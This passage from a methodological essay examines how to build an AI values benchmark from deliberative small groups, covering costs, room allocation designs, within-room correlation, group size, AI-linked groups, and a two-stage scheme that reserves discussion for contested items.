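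Short online sessions can make recruitment more expensive per participant-hour. Gelauff and colleagues point out that in-person organisers often bundled several topics into a weekend to justify the travel, while an online event can be a single two-hour session. This suits a benchmark's scattered items, but it spreads the cost of recruiting each person over fewer hours. At $20 per person, recruitment adds about $8 to each participant-hour if people stay for 2.4 hours, and $2 if they come back until they have done ten. The second option would need only 3,750 people, but the benchmark would depend more heavily on each of them.

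A benchmark that replaced a fifth of its verdicts each year, as a permanent operation, might eventually produce them more cheaply than it did at first. DemocracyNext argues that permanent assemblies cost less to run because their staff build up expertise. The benchmark's operators would still need to pay people to discuss 1,000 items a year, which would cost around $400,000 if nothing became cheaper.

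### What surveys, crowdworkers and models cost

A probability-sample survey selects people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, which makes it the most reliable way to find out what a population thinks now. If 1,000 people each spent a minute on an item at $15 an hour, their time would cost $250, more than twice the pay for three rooms of ten. A good survey therefore isn't necessarily cheaper than deliberation.

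Firms also charge for recruiting and keeping a panel. At an assumed $1 per answer, a survey of 1,000 people would cost $1,000 per item and $5 million for the benchmark. At about 41 cents per answer, the survey would cost $406.50 per item, the same as the fuller estimate for deliberation. Organisers could save money by reusing existing survey questions, as GlobalOpinionQA does, but then they couldn't choose the questions, and no existing survey covers most of the scenarios a chatbot faces.

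Crowdworkers cost less because researchers usually recruit fewer of them and don't try to represent a whole population. Platforms such as Prolific charge a fee on top of participants' pay. If the fee were a third of pay, thirty one-minute judgments would cost $10 instead of $7.50, but discussion groups recruited through the same platform would also cost a third more, so the comparison wouldn't change. Asking crowdworkers to spend five minutes reading the arguments on both sides would bring the pay to $37.50, a third of the cost of discussion. A benchmark could use this as a cheap middle option, although it would need the same agendas as the discussions.

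Model-generated labels cost very little. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 400 for each item, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each label costs 1.5 cents and 5,000 labels cost $75. The figure of under $4 for GPT-4 to rate a 45-minute discussion is from 2024, so it is a poor guide to current prices.

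This table uses pay, or the assumed token price for the model, without recruitment or agendas:

| Source | Cost per item | Cost of 5,000 items | What the label means | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of ten | $112.50 | $562,500 | What thirty people think after hearing both sides | Choice of arguments, dropout, pressure to agree |
| Survey of 1,000 people | $250 | $1.25 million | What a population says now | Weakly held views, wording, people who don't reply |
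| Thirty crowdworkers | $7.50 | $37,500 | What people who do paid tasks say after a minute | Haste, inconsistency, a sample unlike the public |
| One language model | $0.015 | $75 | What that model answers when asked | Training data, wording of the prompt, errors shared with the models under test |

### Why the cheapest label may not be a bargain

The rows in the table measure different things. Suppose 18 of 30 crowdworkers say that a tutoring chatbot should write a student's essay, but only 11 of 30 people say so after discussing it. Spending another $75 on 300 more crowdworkers would give the organisers a more precise estimate of how many crowdworkers favour it at first glance, but the estimate would stay near 60%. The extra labels would be wasted if the organisers wanted to know what people think after discussion.

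Collecting repeated labels from one model is even less useful. Asking it the same question 100 times costs $1.50 and shows how much its answers vary, but all 100 answers come from the same training. The model may also make the same mistakes as the models the benchmark tests, which would then score well for making them, and nobody could detect this from its labels alone.

Participants answer each item before they discuss it, so three rooms of ten also produce thirty quick answers. This reduces the extra cost of deliberation from $112.50 to about $105 per item. The organisers also get a transcript of people's reasons, which they would have to pay for separately in a survey.

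The extra $105 per item is worth paying only if discussion changes what the benchmark stores. If it stored only majority verdicts and one in nine changed, as in the 32-country forum, discussion would change about 556 of the 5,000 verdicts, at about $945 in pay per change. With thirty people per item, some of those changes would be due to chance. A benchmark that stored the full spread of answers would probably gain something from discussion on nearly every item.

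## Dividing thousands of items among small groups

The running example has 3,750 rooms and 5,000 items, and each room can discuss only four items. The organisers must decide which items each room gets and how many people to put in it. These choices cost little compared with participants' pay, but they determine how precise each verdict is and whether verdicts from different rooms can be compared.

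### Which rooms discuss which items

In the simplest form of random allocation, software draws four items for each room. The 3,750 rooms have 15,000 places in total, enough for each item to go to three rooms. But if the software draws from the full set of items each time, about 250 items would by chance get no room at all, and about 420 would get six or more.

To solve this, the software shuffles all 5,000 items and deals them into 1,250 agendas of four, and it does this three times. Each item therefore goes to exactly three rooms, nearly always alongside different items each time.

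Giving the same agenda to three rooms would be simpler and would let them share an expert panel. With reshuffled agendas, every room would need its own panel, which would triple the experts' fees to $1.125 million. But fixed agendas split the benchmark into 1,250 sets of rooms with no items in common. If the three rooms in one set happened to contain unusually permissive people, the organisers would see four permissive verdicts and have no way to tell why.

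An incomplete block design makes the rooms overlap on purpose. Statisticians call things that people judge together a block, and the block is incomplete if it holds only some of the items. The design is balanced if every pair of items shares a block equally often. With twelve items, nine rooms and four items per room, perfect balance is impossible, because an item meets only nine others across its three rooms and there are eleven. The next best thing is that no pair meets twice:

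| Room | First item | Second item | Third item | Fourth item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| D | 2 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| F | 7 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| G | 3 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| H | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Every item appears in three rooms, each time at a different point in the session, and any two rooms share exactly one item. Suppose participants rate how acceptable a chatbot's response is, from 0 to 10. Room A gives its four items an average of 7.0, while the other rooms give them 5.5. Room A is therefore 1.5 points more lenient than the rest and has raised the verdict on each of its items by half a point. The organisers can estimate the leniency of all nine rooms this way and subtract it.

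The correction makes sense only if a high rating means the same thing on every item. A permissive group will give a high rating to an item on whether a chatbot should help a user and a low rating to one on whether it should refuse. The organisers would have to word the items in the same direction, or correct only within sets of similar items.

### Anchor items

With 5,000 items, a room shares items with at most eight others. The organisers can therefore compare most rooms only through a chain of intermediate rooms, and each link adds error. If many rooms discuss the same anchor item, the organisers can compare those rooms directly.

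Suppose the benchmark has 20 anchors, and every room discusses one of them and three ordinary items. Keeping three rooms per ordinary item would take 5,000 rooms instead of 3,750, and 50,000 participant-hours instead of 37,500. Each anchor would be discussed in 250 rooms, so the organisers would know the verdict on it very precisely.

The organisers would still learn little about any single room's leniency. If ten people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, chance alone moves their average on one anchor by about 0.8 points. If rooms differ in leniency by about 0.5 points, only 29% of the gap between a room's rating and the anchor's usual rating reflects leniency. If a room rates its anchor two points too high, the organisers should therefore subtract only about 0.6 points from its other ratings, because subtracting the full two would make them less accurate.

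Anchors are more useful for spotting changes over time. The software fault that hid the Stanford platform's nudges lasted a year, and comparing rooms that discussed the same items before and during the fault would have shown whether it affected verdicts. Spotting such changes also takes far fewer anchor discussions. If one room in ten discussed an anchor, the organisers would need about 94 extra rooms, or 2.5% more participant-hours, and could probably detect an average drift of six points between the first and second halves of the project.

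A less time-consuming option is for everyone to answer some anchor questions privately, without discussing them. At two minutes per session, this would add 1,250 hours. It would show whether a room happened to contain lenient people, but not whether the discussion had made people more lenient.

### Why thirty people can count as sixteen

People in the same room hear the same arguments. If someone describes a nephew who stopped using a crisis line after it called his parents, the story may sway several listeners, while people in the other two rooms never hear it. A poor connection or an early vote to move on also affects everyone in the room.

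The usual measure of this similarity is ρ, the correlation between the answers of two people in the same room. It is 0 when their answers are no more alike than those of two people from different rooms, and 1 when everyone in a room gives the same answer.

The variance of a room's average shows what similarity costs. With K people whose answers each have variance σ², independent answers would give the average a variance of σ² ÷ K. But the average also contains K(K − 1) ordered pairs of people, and each pair contributes a covariance of ρσ². Adding these and dividing by K² gives:

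variance of the average = (σ² ÷ K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of people by it gives the effective sample, the number of independent people who would produce an equally precise verdict.

Suppose ρ is 0.1. A group of ten then has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so three groups of ten are equivalent to about 16 independent people. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the verdict is 13 percentage points, compared with nine for thirty independent people. Twenty groups of ten are equivalent to about 105 independent people, which lowers the standard error to five points. Ten groups of three take the same participant time as three groups of ten, but their design effect is only 1.2, so they are equivalent to 25 independent people.

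The table shows the effective sample for other values of ρ, with the standard error in brackets:

| ρ | Three groups of ten | Ten groups of three | Twenty groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 (0.09) | 30 (0.09) | 200 (0.04) |
| 0.02 | 25 (0.10) | 29 (0.09) | 169 (0.04) |
| 0.05 | 21 (0.11) | 27 (0.10) | 138 (0.04) |
| 0.1 | 16 (0.13) | 25 (0.10) | 105 (0.05) |
| 0.2 | 11 (0.15) | 21 (0.11) | 71 (0.06) |

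Similarity also limits how much a bigger room adds. When ρ is 0.1, a room of ten counts as about five people, a room of thirty counts as about eight, and no room can count as more than ten.

### What ρ might be

*Beyond Polarization* found that a room's opinion tended to move 1.6 points more for each extra point of support its speakers expressed, which allows a rough estimate of ρ. If rooms' average expressed support had a standard deviation of 0.25, their opinions would vary as a result with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If answers within a room had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, ρ would be about 0.025. If expressed support varied twice as much, ρ would be about 0.09. For these two values of ρ, three groups of ten would count as about 24 and 16 people.

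Both standard deviations are assumptions. The estimate covers only the similarity associated with what speakers said, and other shared influences would raise it. The researchers also left individual room effects out of their regression because each room had discussed only three or five proposals, too few to estimate its effect well.

A benchmark's organisers could estimate ρ from their own data. Suppose three rooms of ten people consider the same item, and 7, 5 and 3 people say yes. The variance of the three shares is 0.04. If the answers were independent, it would be about 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.025. The ratio, 1.6, estimates the design effect, which makes ρ about 0.07. An estimate from one item is nearly worthless, because three rooms can easily differ that much by chance. But averaging the ratio over a pilot of 200 items would estimate ρ to within about 0.03, and the pilot would take only 1,500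 participant-hours. The organisers could then decide how many rooms each item needs before running the rest.

Discussion rules can also affect how similar a room's answers become. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether long-term foreign residents should be able to vote. The 12 groups, of nine to eleven people, talked for about 75 minutes without briefing papers or experts. The moderator opened some groups by asking everyone to state and justify a position, and others by asking people to introduce themselves without taking one.

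Opinions changed most in the groups that took no position at the start, but members of these groups were also the most influenced by each other's initial views. They showed no measurable learning, and their arguments were poor. In the groups that stated positions first, members learned more, argued better and influenced each other least, but they also changed their minds least. Only four groups, all made up of students, followed each rule, so the result is suggestive at best.

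If it holds, an opening round would lower ρ and make each verdict more precise, but it might do so partly by discouraging people from changing their minds. At twenty seconds per person, it would also take a group of ten more than three minutes, about a quarter of the time a room spends on one item.

### The case for smaller groups, and against

The developers of the Stanford platform consider groups of 8 to 15 people ideal. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, say that live conversations become less effective above four to seven people. Smaller groups give more precise verdicts for the same participant time and let each person speak for longer, but their members are less likely to meet anyone who disagrees with them.

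Suppose a fifth of the population thinks that a chatbot should never contact a teenager's parents. Someone from the majority who joins a group of ten has nine partners, and the chance that none of them holds the minority view is 0.8⁹, or 13%. In a group of three, with only two partners, it is 0.8², or 64%. The next table compares three ways of using thirty people for 13.75 minutes per item, with ρ at 0.1:

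| Arrangement | Effective sample | Standard error | Speaking time per person | Chance that a majority member meets the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of ten | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 minutes | 87% |
| Six groups of five | 21 | 0.11 | 2.8 minutes | 59% |
| Ten groups of three | 25 | 0.10 | 4.6 minutes | 36% |

In groups of three, most people in the majority would therefore have nobody from the other side to talk to. The arguments on the screen would still present the minority's case, but nobody in the group would defend it. Researchers disagree about what happens when like-minded people talk. *Beyond Polarization* cites Cass Sunstein's finding that their opinions become more extreme. It also cites a review of eighty papers on deliberation in general, about half of which found more polarization and half less.

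Organisers could use people's pre-discussion answers to spread the minority across groups. But a fifth of thirty people is six, so four of the ten groups of three would still have no one from the minority. A group with a good mix of views on one item may also have a poor mix on the other three items.

A similar problem arises with gender. If half the participants are women, three quarters of groups of three will contain exactly one woman or exactly one man, compared with 2% of groups of ten. Baccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gaps between men and women in speaking time and influence depended on both the number of women in the group and its voting rule.

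The statistical advantage of small groups also rests on the assumption that ρ stays the same when the group shrinks, but three people may influence each other more strongly than ten do. Ten groups of three give a more precise estimate than three groups of ten only if ρ in the groups of three is below 0.45. The three-person charity groups often agreed completely, which suggests a high ρ, but they had an incentive to agree that participants in a Deliberative Poll do not have.

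Groups of three would also require 12,500 rooms instead of 3,750. Software can open the extra rooms easily, but the organisers would need more supervisors, and one dropout would reduce a discussion to two people.

Groups of five or six look like a reasonable compromise when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If a pilot survey shows that only a tenth of people hold the minority view, shrinking the group would be a mistake, because even a group of ten has a 35% chance of including none of them.

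### Order, fatigue and spillover

The last item on an agenda gets the least time and comes when people may be tired. Changing the order from room to room, as in the twelve-item table, spreads this disadvantage across the items but does not remove it.

It also lets the organisers measure the disadvantage. In the running example, 37,500 pairs of answers would come from items that groups discussed first, and another 37,500 from items they discussed last. The organisers could detect a gap of about one percentage point between the two in the share of people who changed their answers. To find out whether tiredness or shortage of time caused the gap, they would have to give every item the same number of minutes in some of the rooms.

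Spillover happens when discussing one item changes a group's verdict on another. A group might decide that a chatbot should not tell parents about a teenager's self-harm, because people must be able to trust it. If the next item asks whether a chatbot should report a user who is planning a robbery, the group may apply the same argument or feel it has to be consistent. A group that started with the robbery might have put safety first on both items.

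Spillover can help people work out a principle by comparing cases, but it is a problem for a benchmark because the verdict on an item would depend on which items came before it. With fixed agendas in a fixed order, all three rooms would have the same spillover, so their verdicts would agree and the organisers would never notice it. Reshuffled agendas give each item up to nine different neighbours, so the spillover mostly shows up as disagreement between rooms.

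The organisers could also label each item by subject and keep related items apart. But participants would then have to take in four unrelated sets of arguments in an hour, whereas related items could share much of their briefing. In the New Haven poll, discussing the airport barely moved views on tax sharing, which is some evidence that unrelated items are safe to combine.

The simplest way to test whether related items affect each other is to put a few hundred pairs on shared agendas and randomise the order within each pair. This would need no extra groups. If people's verdicts on the robbery item moved towards privacy only when it came second, the organisers would know to separate such items.

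### Linking small groups

Another way to get the benefits of both small and large groups is to pass arguments between small groups. The California company Unanimous AI calls its method conversational swarm intelligence and compares it to the way fish in a school respond to their neighbours. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) describes software that divides a large group into overlapping subgroups of four to seven people, each with an AI agent that exchanges content with other subgroups. One design in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023) has 80 groups, each with an AI observer that voices ideas from one group in neighbouring groups. A group of five who all favour telling the parents could then hear why another group thinks it would be dangerous.

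The best evidence for the method comes from fantasy football, a task very different from judging values. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, asked groups of 25 to 30 people to choose players for a weekly contest over 11 weeks. The groups discussed their choices by text on the company's platform, Thinkscape, and did better than 66% of the people who filled in a survey alone, a statistically significant advantage over the median individual (p = 0.020).

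The median individual is a weak baseline, since averaging many people's choices often beats it too. Football results also show who was right, whereas value items have no outcome to check against. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, as do all three who ran the company's 2023 study of 81 American voters from a single party. An independent trial would be more convincing, especially one that compared linked groups with unlinked groups of the same size.

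The developers also argue that the design reduces the bias that comes from social influence, because each person responds to only a few others at a time. That may be true within a group. But the purpose of the system is to spread ideas through the whole population, so people in different groups become more alike. If ρ′ is the correlation between people in different linked groups and there are G groups, the design effect becomes:

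1 + (K − 1)ρ + K(G − 1)ρ′

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and linking the groups produces a ρ′ of 0.05. Three groups of ten then count as about 10 people instead of 16. The loss is much worse in a large network, where eighty groups of five count as about 19 people instead of 286. These values are invented, but the pattern holds for any ρ′ above zero because the effective sample cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ′. If an AI agent spread a weak argument early on, recruiting more people into the same network would not correct the error.

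Linked groups also inherit the risks of LLM facilitators, and a consistent preference in the agents' model could reach every room at once.

A Deliberative Poll has a milder form of the same link, because rooms share an expert panel. A misleading answer from one expert could influence all thirty people who judge an item.

Organisers who want to link groups should ask participants to answer each item privately just before the first message from another room arrives, and again at the end. The first answers would keep the larger effective sample that separate rooms provide, and the second would show what the shared arguments changed. Collecting both answers takes about a minute per item.

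## Reserving deliberation for contested items

Every arrangement so far gives each of the 5,000 items the same number of rooms, whether or not people disagree about it. A two-stage scheme spends less on items that seem settled. Organisers first collect individual judgments on every item. For example, 30 one-minute answers per item from crowdworkers would cost $37,500 in pay for the whole benchmark. Groups then discuss only the items where discussion is likely to change the verdict.

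*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a similar process for labelling toxic language in speech samples. Each annotator labelled the samples alone, then saw the majority's labels and flagged any that seemed wrong. The group discussed only the flagged samples and those for which every annotator had chosen a different label. It usually agreed on a label, and otherwise recorded "No consensus".

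### Three causes of disagreement

A split vote doesn't by itself show that an item is worth discussing. Some disagreement comes from careless answers, and organisers can reduce their effect by asking more people. The rest mostly comes from unclear wording, missing facts or conflicting values.

Suppose an item reads, "Should a chatbot keep what a child tells it private?" Two people with the same values could give opposite answers because one imagines a six-year-old and the other a seventeen-year-old, or because one takes "private" to mean hidden from parents and the other takes it to mean hidden from advertisers. A group would spend its time discovering this, and different groups might settle on different ages. An editor could rewrite the item in minutes to remove the ambiguity.

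Another item might read, "A user who takes an antidepressant asks a chatbot to order St John's wort, a herbal remedy. Should it simply place the order?" People who think the herb is harmless will say yes, while those who know it can react dangerously with many antidepressants will say no. Adding one sentence to the item would tell everyone about the danger without a discussion.

The third cause of disagreement is that people weigh values differently. One example is the item "A fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she has been hurting herself and asks it not to tell her parents. Should it tell them?" People can understand this perfectly and know the same facts, yet still weigh her safety against her trust differently. Editing the item won't resolve that. Discussion may not either, but people who hear how others weigh the two may change their answers, so this is the kind of item to reserve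 for group deliberation.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) give a similar list in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They name five sources of trouble (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity) and argue that these need different remedies. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) reports that sorting people by the values behind their answers removes nearly all the disagreement in some sets of moral judgments. Part of this reduction may be an artifact of the method, if the reasons used to sort people also revealed their answers.

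Organisers can add a missing fact to an item only if they know what it is. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, notes that annotators in conflict zones can disagree about hate speech as much as 71% of the time, and that only discussion among local experts brings out the context that would settle the disagreement. Some items with missing facts therefore need group discussion, but one or two groups may be enough to identify the fact.

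### When annotators talk it over

The best evidence about which disagreements people can resolve comes from paid annotators. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. One task was to judge whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to judge whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a question that has a right answer under official guidelines.

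Software put people into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their answers in a text chat, came back an hour later for a second round, and then privately chose an answer again or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers measured the initial disagreement on each case by its entropy:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of people who answered yes. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.85 for sarcasm and 0.61 for places.

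People's explanations for a disagreement predicted whether they would resolve it. Across 308 groups, the odds of reaching agreement were almost 90% lower if everyone in the group attributed the disagreement to personal taste than if nobody did. The odds were about three quarters lower if everyone blamed a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Blaming missing context did not lower the odds, and groups that blamed it and then agreed were more likely to agree on the right answer.

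This fits the three causes well. But a group's failure to agree is a problem only if the organisers want a single label. If the benchmark records each person's private answer, a group that stays split can still be informative, provided some people changed their answers.

Schaekermann and colleagues also tested whether discussion was necessary. Twenty-four people reconsidered their answers without discussion, and another 26 did so after seeing how others had voted. Neither group improved detectably on the sentences with known answers, while people who discussed them did. The comparison groups were small, but this is some of the better evidence that reasons, and not just the sight of a majority, changed people's answers. Discussion groups that started two against one ended up with the majority's answer only about half the time.

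*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) also found that live argument improved accuracy more than a single exchange of reasons. Its system pairs two people who disagree and lets them argue in a chat. On the question of where people had lived, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when people read one written counterargument and could then change their answer. In a word-association game with up to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people played.

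Each chat took 225 seconds of a worker's time on average, compared with 14 for reading a counterargument. Workers took part in fewer chats than they read counterarguments, so the chats took about 7.6 times as long in total for 2.5 times the gain. When Chen and colleagues coded why people had changed their minds about where someone had lived, 79% of the changes came from a convincing argument and 18% from a better understanding of the rules. Clearer rules might have produced those 18% without any chat.

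Neither study shows that discussion improves verdicts on value items. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also uses questions with correct answers, but its design would suit a benchmark's pilot. People answer before and after seeing a debate, and then either discuss it freely, discuss it until they agree, or vote without discussion. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of discussion from the effect of combining votes.

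### Sending each dispute to its own remedy

If different causes need different remedies, organisers need a way to tell the causes apart. In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), people mark a range of acceptable ratings for each item instead of a single point. Suppose five people rate how toxic a comment is from 0 to 10. If all of them mark 2 to 8, the comment is ambiguous. If three mark 1 to 2 and two mark 8 to 9, each person is fairly sure, but they disagree.

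An ambiguous item gets more context, such as the comment it replies to. An item with high disagreement goes to a new group of two or three people, who discuss it and write a guideline for similar cases. Other people then rate the items again using the new context or guidelines.

The researchers tried this on 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia. Among the five most ambiguous items in each set, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the word pairs and 25.7% for the comments. Among the five most disputed items in each set, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. These samples are small, but regression to the mean can't explain the whole gain, because context did not significantly reduce disagreement and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity.

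Guidelines from the discussions had no significant effect when the researchers applied them to every item. A simulation that gave each item the appropriate remedy, and left most items unchanged, lowered average ambiguity and disagreement, but not significantly. The case for targeting is therefore reasonable but rests on little data.

A guideline suits disputes about definitions. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), two researchers labelled 300 sentences from reviews of scientific papers. They then discussed the sentences they disagreed on and settled on a rule that a harsh word is assertive, not toxic, if removing it would weaken the criticism. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.60 to 0.92. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a value item, such a rule would hide the disagreement that the benchmark is meant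 to record. If everyone were told that a child's safety always comes first, they would agree about the fifteen-year-old even if their own views differed.

### Models as a cheap first stage

Recent projects look for disputed cases by comparing the answers of several language models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions and used entropy to find the remarks on which the models disagreed most. Experts labelled some of these and explained their choices, and a model rewrote the labelling instructions accordingly. Models that followed the new instructions matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they followed instructions that experts had spent six months refining.

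Disagreement among models also gives some indication of where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), two crowdworkers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the texts where models agreed least than on those where models agreed most. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Where the models disagreed most, their answers broke the developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often, which suggests the rules were unclear or contradictory there.

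At the 1.5 cents per label assumed earlier, labeling all 5,000 items with six models would cost $450, compared with $37,500 for crowdworkers. But the models should only add items to the list for discussion, because removing items on which they agree would leave their shared assumptions unexamined.

Asking people to predict disagreement is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, people predicted disagreement about places with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and disagreement about sarcasm no better than chance. Value items are probably more like sarcasm.

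### A rule for choosing items

The simplest rule is to rank items by the entropy of the first vote and discuss those at the top. Applied too early, it picks the wrong items. In this invented example, an editor clarifies the first two items and thirty new people vote on each:

| Item | First vote for yes | Entropy | Vote after editing | Entropy | Chance that discussion changes the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
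| Child's privacy | 15 of 30 | 1.00 | 24 of 30 | 0.72 | about 1% |
| St John's wort | 18 of 30 | 0.97 | 3 of 30 | 0.47 | almost none |
| Fifteen-year-old's self-harm | 20 of 30 | 0.92 | no edit needed | 0.92 | about 10% |

The self-harm item moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Entropy is a sensible guide to which items need deliberation after the cheap remedies have been applied. Those remedies cost about $20 per item, which covers fifteen minutes of editing and thirty new answers.

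The last column converts the ranking into an amount that organisers can compare with the price. Suppose the change in an item's support after discussion has a standard deviation of ten points, close to the larger shifts in the 32-country forum. The thirty votes on the self-harm item have a standard error of nearly nine points, so the combined standard deviation is about 13 points. Support would have to fall by 17 points, from 67% to 50%, to change the majority. That is 1.3 standard deviations, which gives a chance of about 10% under a normal distribution.

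Paying twenty groups costs $750, so organisers would spend about $7,500 for each majority verdict that changed on items like this one. The figure would be more than $75,000 for items like the privacy question and $1,500 for an evenly split item. Organisers can start with the items that have the lowest cost per changed verdict and continue until the money runs out.

This rule can also distinguish between items with the same vote. In the New Haven poll, discussion moved opinion almost twice as far on tax sharing, an unfamiliar issue, as on the airport. If shifts on an unfamiliar question about chatbots had a standard deviation of 15 points, a 20-to-10 vote would have a 17% chance of changing sides. If shifts on a familiar dispute had a standard deviation of five points, the chance would be 5%. A pilot could estimate the standard deviation for each subject.

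Both rules are less useful for a benchmark that stores the full spread of answers, because a close first vote does not show where answers will shift most.

### What the scheme saves

If the organisers choose the 500 items with the best prospects and give each one twenty groups, they need 10,000 group discussions. These fit into 2,500 rooms and take 25,000 participant-hours, a tenth of what twenty groups for every item would take. That is also a third less than the running example needs for three groups per item, and the verdict on each contested item would come from 200 people instead of thirty.

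The saving on agendas is larger, because nobody has to write arguments for the other 4,500 items:

| Cost | Three groups for all 5,000 items | Twenty groups for 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | none | $37,500 |
| Editing and new votes on 1,000 items | none | $20,000 |
| Agendas, at $150 per item | $750,000 | $75,000 |
| Pay for discussion | $562,500 | $375,000 |
| Total | $1,312,500 | $507,500 |

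The 500-item limit reflects the budget, not an estimate of how many items people really dispute. If 1,000 items needed twenty groups each, the discussions and agendas would cost twice as much.

### Agreement that might not survive discussion

Suppose an item reads, "A chatbot reminds an elderly man to take his pills. Should it tell his daughter whenever he skips one?" In a one-minute vote, 27 of 30 people might say yes because they picture a worried daughter. In a discussion, someone may ask whether the man agreed to this, and someone else may point out that he could start lying to the chatbot. The majority might then say no. A two-stage scheme would record the 27 votes without holding the discussion that might have reversed the result.

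Any method that uses disagreement to decide what needs attention can miss errors that everyone makes. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption. The chats in *Cicero* have the same problem. The software starts them only between people with different answers, so a question that everyone gets wrong in the same way is never discussed.

Even a low rate of such reversals would matter because there are so many settled items. If discussion changed the majority verdict on 40% of the 500 contested items, it would change 200 verdicts. If it would also have changed the verdict on 5% of the 4,500 settled items, the benchmark would contain 225 verdicts that people would reject after discussion.

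Some evidence suggests that the reversal rate is lower for items on which people initially agreed. Of the nine proposals announced from the 32-country forum, support crossed 50% for only one, which had started at 49%. However, nine selected proposals are a poor guide to thousands of scenarios, and nobody seems to have published a reversal rate for items with initial agreement.

### Auditing the items that seem settled

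The organisers can measure the rate themselves by sending groups a random sample of the 4,500 uncontested items. The sample has to be random because the rate among items picked for looking suspicious would not generalise to the rest.

If 5% of the items would reverse, the chance that a sample of n items contains none of them is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. If an audit of 59 items found no reversals, the organisers could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below 5%. With twenty groups per item, the audit would take 2,950 participant-hours, which adds 12% to the main programme.

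An audit of that size can detect reversals but can't measure their rate precisely. One reversal among 59 items would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 9%. To estimate a rate of 5% to within two points either way, the organisers would need 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² = 456 items, or about 415 after adjusting for the pool of only 4,500. At twenty groups each, these would take 20,750 hours, nearly as many as the contested items.

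Using three groups per item would cut the total to about 3,100 hours but would produce false alarms. If ρ, the similarity of answers within a room, is 0.1, three groups of ten give about as much information as 16 independent respondents. An item with 70% support would appear to reverse by chance about 4% of the time, which is almost the rate of reversals the audit is meant to detect. The organisers could instead start with three groups and send an item to seventeen more groups only if its support fell below 65%. This might apply to about 50 items and bring the total to roughly 5,200 hours. The agendas for 415 items would cost another $62,000.

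Comparing participants' answers before and after the discussion would show whether it changed their minds or whether the crowdworkers' vote was unrepresentative.

The audit could still understate the problem, because a group of ten may well contain nobody who disagrees with the common view. The agenda then has to include the strongest argument against that view, but its writer may share everyone else's assumption. The audit's writers should therefore include people with first-hand experience of the situation, such as older people whose relatives monitor them.

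If the audit found a 5% rate, discussing all the remaining items would be a poor response. It would take about 225,000 participant-hours to correct 225 verdicts, or 1,000 hours each, compared with 125 for each changed verdict among the contested items. The organisers could instead correct for the selection statistically, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does when it divides a small amount of human annotation unevenly across groups of people. They could also read the transcripts of the reversals for a feature the items share. If most involved someone outside the conversation, like the man with the pills, the organisers could send other items of that kind to groups even if the first vote had been lopsided.

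## Predicting verdicts on items no group discussed

In the two-stage scheme, groups discuss 500 of the 5,000 items, plus those audited from the other 4,500. Each remaining item keeps the verdict of a one-minute vote. Organisers who publish that vote as a deliberated verdict are in effect predicting that discussion would not have changed it. They could try to make a better prediction from the items that groups did discuss.

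### The forecast that nobody changes their mind

The no-change forecast assumes the majority will stay the same after deliberation, so it needs only the first vote, and it is hard to beat. It would have predicted the correct majority for eight of the nine proposals announced from the 32-country forum, or 89%. A language model that predicted majorities with 85% accuracy would therefore do worse than this forecast, although its accuracy would sound impressive.

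The no-change forecast is less accurate for the share of people in favour, which it would have missed by 12 points on one of those proposals. A prediction method could therefore be useful for a benchmark that stores the spread of answers but not for one that stores majorities. Anyone who tests a method should also report the error of the no-change forecast.

### Three ways to predict a verdict

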